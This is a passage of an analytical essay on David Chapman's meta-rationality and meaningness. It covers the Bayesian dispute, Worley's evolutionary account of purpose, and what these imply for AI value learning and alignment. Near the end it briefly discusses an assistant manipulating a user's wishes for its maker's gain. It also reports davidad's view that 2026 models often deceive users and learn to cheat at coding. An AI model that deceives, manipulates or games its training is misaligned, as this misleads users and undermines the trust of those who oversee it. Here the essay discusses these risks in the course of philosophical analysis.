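Another puzzle connects meta-rationality with *Meaningness*. Its rule is that the figures on the left have four line segments and the ones on the right have five. One figure on the right is a letter H, which most people would say has three. To get five, the solver has to count each upright as two segments, divided where the crossbar meets it. Neither count is objectively correct, but only counting five solves the puzzle.

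Chapman holds that nebulosity affects knowledge in the same way it affects meaning. Where people draw the lines between objects or categories depends partly on what they are doing, although the world's patterns limit their choice. A formal method needs definite objects and categories, so someone has to decide what to count before the method can start, and no method can guarantee that they decide well.

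This is why Chapman writes that "Rationalism is a species of eternalism". Rationalists, in his sense, want a method of reasoning to give them the certainty that other eternalists want from meanings. Like other eternalists, they can become nihilists when they are disappointed. Chapman says this commonly happens when they discover that no method is universally reliable and conclude that knowledge is impossible.

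Chapman distinguishes nebulosity from uncertainty. Plenty of people who like formal methods have never expected certainty from them, and many reason with probabilities for that reason, but probabilities address only uncertainty. Someone who hasn't opened the refrigerator may think there is a 60% chance of finding water in it, but that estimate doesn't help them decide whether the water in an eggplant would count.

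### The dispute with Bayesians

Many people in the rationalist community call themselves Bayesians, after a rule for changing one's confidence in a hypothesis H in the light of evidence E:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, or the person's confidence in the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E|H) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. To get P(E), the person multiplies those two numbers for each hypothesis under consideration and adds up the results.

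Chapman's early criticism of "pop Bayesianism" was that it uses a formula to dress up common sense. The LessWrong post *What Bayesianism taught me* quotes him as saying that it amounts to not being too sure of your beliefs, and asking why anyone needs to be told this and how the formula helps.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in a 2013 Slate Star Codex post, *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"*, that people have this common sense in everyday life but lose it in unfamiliar situations. As a medical student, he discussed a psychiatric patient who had made vaguely suicidal remarks. Another student insisted that the man had to be committed unless they were totally certain he was safe, and laughed when Alexander pointed out that there was some chance the student would shoot himself too. Alexander presents Bayesianism as an alternative both to people who think they have proved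 their beliefs and to people who refuse to believe anything.

In the comments, Chapman said that Bayesianism was "extremely limited" as an account of good thinking, though not wrong. When he made this criticism, people told him that Bayesianism just meant being rational and paying attention to evidence, which left the word with almost no meaning. He wanted a version of Bayesianism somewhere between always applying Bayes' rule and merely not being an idiot. A commenter called Vaniver suggested that a Bayesian treats uncertainty as a fact about their own mind, puts numbers on it, and makes decisions by expected value. Chapman asked how often anyone does this, and said that he does it very occasionally.

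A better defence is that good Bayesians don't rely on the rule alone. Andrew Gelman, a leading Bayesian statistician, stressed both building models and checking them. Gelman (2013) suggested that inference can be seen as a way of sharpening what a model implies, to make it easier to check. Readers on LessWrong still answer Chapman along these lines, saying that competent rationalists already question their models and that a new name adds little. Drossbucket's *Metarationality* (2017), a sympathetic introduction to Chapman, quotes a LessWrong commenter who found many useful tools in the community's founding essays but thought "post-rationality" was mostly a claim to higher status.

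Chapman can accept most of this. He says nobody can apply a rational method without making meta-rational choices, though people often make them by default. On his account, Gelman's model checking is meta-rationality done well. The two sides then agree about good practice but still dispute whether Bayesian theory can explain how people choose their models.

The puzzle with the blobs shows why that is difficult. Suppose a solver starts with three possible rules, about roundness, number of sides and the direction of the indentation, and gives each a prior of one third. The boxes contradict all three, so P(E|H) is zero for each, and P(E), their weighted sum, is also zero. Applying Bayes' rule then means dividing zero by zero. A careful Bayesian reserves some probability for "none of these", but nobody can calculate how likely the boxes would be under a rule they haven't thought of. In theory,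 the solver could start with a prior over every rule a computer could apply, which would include the right one, but no person could work through such a list. In *The probability of green cheese*, Chapman says there seems to be no way of assigning priors that is both rationally justifiable and practically feasible. He thinks this rules out probability as a universal theory of reasoning, but not its use in particular cases.

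Chapman's own advice about probability is modest. If a calculation gives a probability of 0.9837 that the moon is made of green cheese, people reject it because they know better and know that simplified models can fail. He recommends asking whether the simplification is sensible and checking the results against reality. In *Meta-rationality* in June 2026, he added that people should ask whether another approach to uncertainty would be better. Gelman would have little reason to object to any of this.

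### Telling whether it works

Bayesians can check their confidence against results. Someone who says they are 90% sure should be right about nine times in ten, and Vaniver recommends checking whether the real figure is closer to seven. Chapman has no comparable measure for meta-rationality. He says its purpose isn't to find true beliefs or optimal actions, because that is the role of rationality. In *Meta-rational practices*, Chapman (2024) also says there can't be a technical manual for meta-rationality.

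Chapman claims that people who get good at meta-rationality become better at finding true beliefs and optimal actions. A company could test this claim by training half of its engineers and comparing their results with the others'. Chapman relies on case studies, including one on choosing a web framework and one on managing pain. These can show what the skill looks like, but not how much of a good result was due to meta-rationality rather than experience or luck.

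In a single case, the natural test is whether the result serves its purpose, such as whether the thirsty person gets a drink or the rule fits all twelve boxes. In the LessWrong discussion of *Outline of Metarationality*, a reader objects that knowing what is useful already requires knowing about reality. For instance, whether an eggplant holds enough water to keep two people alive in the desert is a fact about eggplants. Chapman can accept this, since he leaves finding true beliefs to rationality. The fact is worth knowing because of the two people's purpose, and their survival depends on it.

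This test works well when people already know what they want. The schoolteacher doesn't, because she is trying to decide what her work should be for. If she takes the software job and enjoys the money, her choice could be a success or a mistake, depending on whether she should have wanted money or stayed with her pupils.

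## How rationalist readers apply the view to purpose, ethics and AI alignment

The teacher with the job offer needs to know what is worth wanting, and Chapman gives no general answer. Gordon Seidoh Worley, who defended Chapman on LessWrong against the charge of setting up straw men, tries to give one. In *What is "Meaningness"*, the dialogue with the sceptical reader SpectrumDT, Worley says Chapman uses "meaning" for "purpose", in the broad sense of what people find important and why things matter to them. For Chapman, purpose is only one dimension of meaningness. Worley thinks meaning comes so largely from purpose that one word can replace the other, and presents this as a personal argument, not Chapman's.

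### Purpose from evolution

Worley soon starts using "purpose" in a second sense, and admits it. This sense comes from cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves by feedback. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a set temperature and switches the heating on or off to close the gap, so its purpose is to keep the room at the set temperature. Worley pictures a person as layers of many feedback loops, often with conflicting goals. Since evolution built the loops, Worley concludes that people's ultimate purposes are survival and reproduction, and that goals are the particular things each person pursues to serve those purposes. Someone may want to write good LessWrong posts because they bring status, and people want status because it tends to bring resources and mates.

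SpectrumDT says this picture doesn't match their experience. They have at times been so unhappy that they felt almost suicidal, and they needed some persuasion before agreeing to have one child. What they value most is their own well-being and other people's. Worley answers that the theory can be true even if people feel no drive to reproduce, because evolution could have produced minds that care about well-being, which usually goes along with staying alive and having healthy children. SpectrumDT suspects that a theory this flexible can't be tested, and Worley concedes that it is still hard to prove. Worley does predict that the most reliable way to treat depression is to improve people's lives in whatever respect makes their goals seem out of reach, but someone who knew nothing about evolution could predict the same.

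Even if the theory is true, it doesn't tell anyone what to do. Worley, who thinks even tastes in food aren't purely subjective, still says there is no right answer about what to care about, and many subjectivists would agree. The theory doesn't help the teacher much, because a higher salary and a respected place in a town where she knows everyone would both help her raise children.

The evolutionary account also fits awkwardly with Chapman's, because a purpose that everyone has in all circumstances looks more like the fixed purposes of eternalism than like the meaning that arises when two strangers interact on a sidewalk. Worley qualifies the account by saying that the answer depends on current scientific knowledge, and that a system's purpose can seem to change with what one counts as the system. Worley doesn't know whether Chapman would endorse this part of the argument, and suggests that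 Chapman talks about interaction to stay close to experience and leave its origins aside.

### Whether some ethics are better than others

SpectrumDT points out that customs have varied wildly, and asks whether all values are equally good as long as someone can explain how they arose. Worley says no, because all human beings share certain concerns, including safety, love, esteem, autonomy and understanding, and norms are better or worse depending on how well they serve those concerns. A community considering a ban on gossip could look at communities that already have one, or try it for a while and see whether people become happier and safer.

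Chapman says people can judge claims about meaning by evidence, and Worley describes what that evidence might be and what standard it should meet. But a trial may show both good and bad effects. Suppose a ban makes an office more cheerful, but new employees no longer hear which manager bullies people. Worley can't settle the matter by adding up the effects, because Worley rejects utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall. Worley doubts that anyone can measure goodness precisely enough, or that people's different concerns reduce to a single quantity. The office's members can learn from the trial what the ban does, but they still have to decide which effect matters more.

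Slavery is a harder case for Worley, who says that the shared concerns are missing or distorted only in extreme societies that have proved unstable. Slaveholding societies lasted for centuries. Enslaved people wanted safety and autonomy as much as anyone did, but slavery served their owners' interests. To condemn it, Worley has to assume that everyone's concerns count. He does assume this, since he criticises norms that serve one group's idea of what is good for humanity, but finding out what people want can't show that everyone's concerns count.

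SpectrumDT reduces the account to three conclusions: people have moral intuitions because they evolved to be social, they should be nice and not evil, and in any difficult dilemma they "will have to wing it". Worley accepts the third and says people already do this, though their intuitions carry real information about how to make the world a good place to live. SpectrumDT also complains that Chapman often calls moral claims correct or incorrect but almost never justifies his own. Worley generally likes Chapman's judgements, but says this is because they share many values, and doesn't know whether Chapman is right.

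Worley isn't sure that Chapman's project can work. Very few people reach this attitude through theory alone, and Worley and Chapman both relied on Buddhist practice, in different lineages. A clear explanation may fail because the reader has never had the experience it refers to. SpectrumDT ended the conversation by saying that neither of them had taught anything substantial about meaningness. Worley's explanation would account for this, but so would the simpler hypothesis that the theory doesn't contain much.

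### Better without AI

According to a short profile on the forum, Worley has also written a lot about AI safety and has a currently dormant safety organisation. According to a review, Worley's book *Fundamental Uncertainty* argues that people can never be certain of the truth, rely on assumptions that help them reach their goals, and so can know only truths that depend on what they care about. This is close to Chapman's view of the water in the refrigerator, but it isn't an application of that view. Alignment writers seldom seem to use Chapman's account of meaning, and the main attempt to connect it with AI is his own.

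Chapman made that attempt in *Better without AI*, a web book from 2023. He warns that AI could end the world but is more likely to destroy people's ability to make sense of it, as governments and companies follow strategies that their own leaders can't understand. In the chapter closest to *Meaningness*, "Motivation, morals, and monsters", Chapman (2023) argues that people who speculate about autonomous AI assume simplistic theories of motivation and mistake them for ethical theories, and that building AI systems on these ideas would produce monsters.

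A theory of motivation explains what moves someone to act, while an ethical theory concerns what they ought to do. People can easily confuse the two because decision theorists often describe a rational agent as maximising expected utility, and utilitarians describe right action in much the same words. Someone who confuses them may think that an AI would be good if it maximised whatever people are already trying to get. On Monday afternoon the teacher was trying to get money, so an AI designed this way would have accepted the software job for her before the retirement party.

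The audiobook summary in Fluidity's *Diverse Forms Of Agency* (2023) warns against assuming that only human-like agency is dangerous, since AI systems could cause similar harms in inhuman ways. A later chapter, "Meaningful Futurism", holds that a likeable future has to be meaningful as well as materially comfortable, and that people must imagine such a future to bring it about. This chapter draws more directly on Chapman's interest in meaning, but it discusses what people should hope for without specifying what engineers should build.

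LessWrong readers gave the book a mixed reception. One called it particularly strong. Another liked Chapman's proposal to treat generated content as a consumer hazard, because people without the skills for theoretical alignment work could help with it, but thought he was too quick to dismiss alignment theory as abstract and unconcerned with plausibility. This reader accepted that the dismissal might win over people who distrust long deductive arguments for doom, but disliked distorting the facts to persuade them. The complaint has some force, because an objection to crude theories of motivation counts only against researchers who rely on them, and some alignment proposals start from the fact that people don't fully know what they want.

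### From meanings to values

*A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025) explains why a theory like Chapman's might matter to engineers. According to *a conflict between ai alignment and philosophical competence*, a good alignment researcher seems to need a correct understanding of the nature of values, but philosophers haven't agreed on one, so researchers should be uncertain. If Chapman's theory is one of the candidates, it suggests an argument about how an AI could learn what people value:

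1. What matters to people exists in their interactions with their circumstances.
2. So nobody has a finished list of values in their head.
3. So an AI can't learn people's values by extracting such a list from their brains, their answers or their past behaviour.
4. It can learn them only by taking part in situations with people, and it has to go on learning as the situations change.

Only the first step is Chapman's. The other three are extrapolations from it and shouldn't be attributed to him or to Worley. The argument doesn't depend on the more radical claim, associated with the writer Alexei Turchin, that human values don't exist. Chapman thinks meanings exist, so an AI could still be wrong about them.

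Suppose a man has bought the cheapest pasta, tinned tomatoes and wine every week for three years, and he asks a shopping assistant to order dinner for Friday. If the assistant treats his purchases as a record of his values, it will conclude that he cares about low prices and order the usual. But on Friday his daughter is bringing her fiancé to meet him for the first time. A better assistant would ask whether Friday was a special occasion and might then suggest a leg of lamb. Seeing this, he may realise he would rather cook the pasta his daughter loved as a child. The assistant then orders pasta and tomatoes after all, but for a reason that wasn't in his purchase history and that he couldn't have given before he saw the suggestion.

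The example makes the argument look stronger than it is. An economist could say that the man had stable preferences all along, since a list of values can include conditions: he wanted cheap food on ordinary evenings and food that would please his daughter when she visited. Chapman would probably reply, as he does about the word "water", that no list of conditions would be long enough. Palladium's *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, which doesn't rely on his theory, makes the related argument that benevolent AI, as people now formulate the problem, is doomed to fail, partly because making human values explicit means turning them into concepts. But both replies apply to values that someone writes down, and a system that had learned how people behave when their children bring someone home wouldn't need to write anything down.

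The last step has a further problem, which Chapman's rainbow analogy illustrates. A physicist who knows the positions of the sun, the droplets and the observer can work out where a rainbow will appear without going outside. Someone who knew the father well enough might predict the pasta in the same way. An AI therefore needs to take part only if it can't find out enough beforehand, or if taking part changes what the person wants. This leaves a more modest conclusion, which many people who reject Chapman's theory of meaning would also accept, that past choices are evidence of what mattered in past circumstances and that an assistant should ask the person when circumstances are new.

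Taking part also creates a risk of manipulation. If seeing the lamb helped to form the father's wish, an assistant whose maker earned more on lamb could have helped to form a different one. Someone who believes in a finished list can call this manipulation because the assistant moved the father away from what he really wanted. On the interactive view, there may be nothing so definite to compare his new wish with, so Chapman would need another way to tell help from manipulation. He could ask whether the father would still approve of the choice if he knew that the maker earned more on lamb.

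### Extrapolating what people want

That test resembles coherent extrapolated volition, a well-known alignment proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong. He suggested it as the target for an extremely advanced AI, provided its makers were extremely confident that they could align the AI with something so complicated. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines it, roughly, as what existing humans would want the AI to do if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The AI would act on these wishes to the extent that most people, extrapolated this way, would want the same things. For instance, nearly everyone might object to an AI turning them into paperclips.

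The argument about missing lists does little to weaken this proposal, which involves working out what people would want rather than looking up what they already want. An interactive theory raises a different problem. If what matters depends on circumstances, a teacher who thinks as fast as a superintelligence and knows how each pupil's life will turn out might have preferences that suit only her, because her circumstances are very different from the real teacher's. Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that the imagined teacher is deciding what the AI should do for the real one, much as people advise friends whose situations they don't share.

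The proposal would still have a problem if its outcome depended on the order in which people learned things and heard arguments. Chapman thinks there is often no exact fact about what something means, so he has reason to expect this in some cases. The proposal would then give no guidance in those cases, which may be acceptable for a choice between two decent jobs but not when an AI has to act one way or the other.

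davidad, who directs a research programme on safeguarded AI at the British agency ARIA, expects the different routes to converge. Vals and davidad, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), discuss his reasons. He agrees that human values depend on the path people took to reach them, but he thinks that careful reflection would lead from any of these starting points to the same values, because those values don't depend on human minds. Independent minds, he predicts, would come to value consciousness, compassion and non-coercion. They would not all come to value making incense offerings.

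### What language models learn from text

The older, more basic worry about teaching values to machines was how to define those values in code. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so a programmer who wanted an AI to promote it would have to define it all the way down to mathematical operators. Language models have largely removed that obstacle, because they learn from text how people use the word. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT with human feedback, and people preferred its answers to those of a model more than a hundred times its size without this training. Later that year Anthropic showed that a model could produce much of its own training data from a short list of principles in plain English. If a child asks a current model how to find the farm where the family dog went to live, it can infer that the dog probably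 died and suggest asking a parent.

As Chapman would expect, this progress shows that a system can use a vague concept well without an exact definition. But it also weakens the argument about values, because the models learned most of their concept of happiness from text, before they had taken part in anyone's life. One could reply that this text records billions of human interactions, and that human feedback is itself a kind of participation. But if reading counts as taking part, the fourth step rules out very little.

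Anthropic's instructions for its Claude models also sound rather like Chapman. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, quotes Claude's constitution, in which the company says that by good values it means care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them in real situations, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". Chapman recommends something similar under the name "ethical responsiveness". But the constitution also lists things Claude should never do, and people were recommending practical wisdom more than two thousand years before either text was written.

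In *Dialogue*, a 2026 conversation with Gabriel Alfour, who disagrees with him, davidad makes a bolder claim. He thinks that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped a "natural abstraction" of good, meaning a concept with its own structure that different kinds of mind could discover. He compares the models to a calculus student who has understood differentiation and still makes mistakes in the exam, but different ones from before. His evidence comes mainly from long conversations with the models. He thinks question-and-answer tests can't detect the change at all, but that someone with over a thousand hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours.

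Alfour finds this unconvincing because models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt, and people who spend hours talking to a model adjust their own judgement to it. If morality were like calculus, Alfour would expect whole classes of moral problems to have agreed solutions by now. davidad replies that mathematicians could find the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral.

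Neither of them is replying to Chapman, but davidad's claim would matter to him if it were true. Values that any reflective mind would discover would meet even the demanding standard of objectivity that Chapman illustrates with monsters in Andromeda. The evidence doesn't show this yet, because a model that has read most of what people have written should have a good grasp of human morality whether morality is objective, subjective or interactive. Evidence for davidad's view would require a model to depart from what people believe and turn out to be right, as the abolitionists did. People would also need a way to recognise that it was right without relying on the model's own persuasiveness.

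Understanding what people value is also different from acting on it. davidad agrees that models in 2026 often try to deceive their users. He blames hostile instructions from the companies that deploy them, and training that rewards success at coding without any reflection. Chapman's distinction between motivation and ethics is useful here, since a model can explain honesty very well and still have learned to cheat. The four-step argument is about how an AI could learn values, so it doesn't help with getting the AI to act on them.

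Alfour also gives a reason for participation that doesn't depend on any theory of what meaning is. People still have to work out important parts of what is good, and they do this partly by making their own decisions and seeing what happens. If they hand those decisions to AI systems because the systems score better on today's measures, they lose what they would have learned. By this argument, the father should plan some of his own dinners even if the assistant can guess what he will want.
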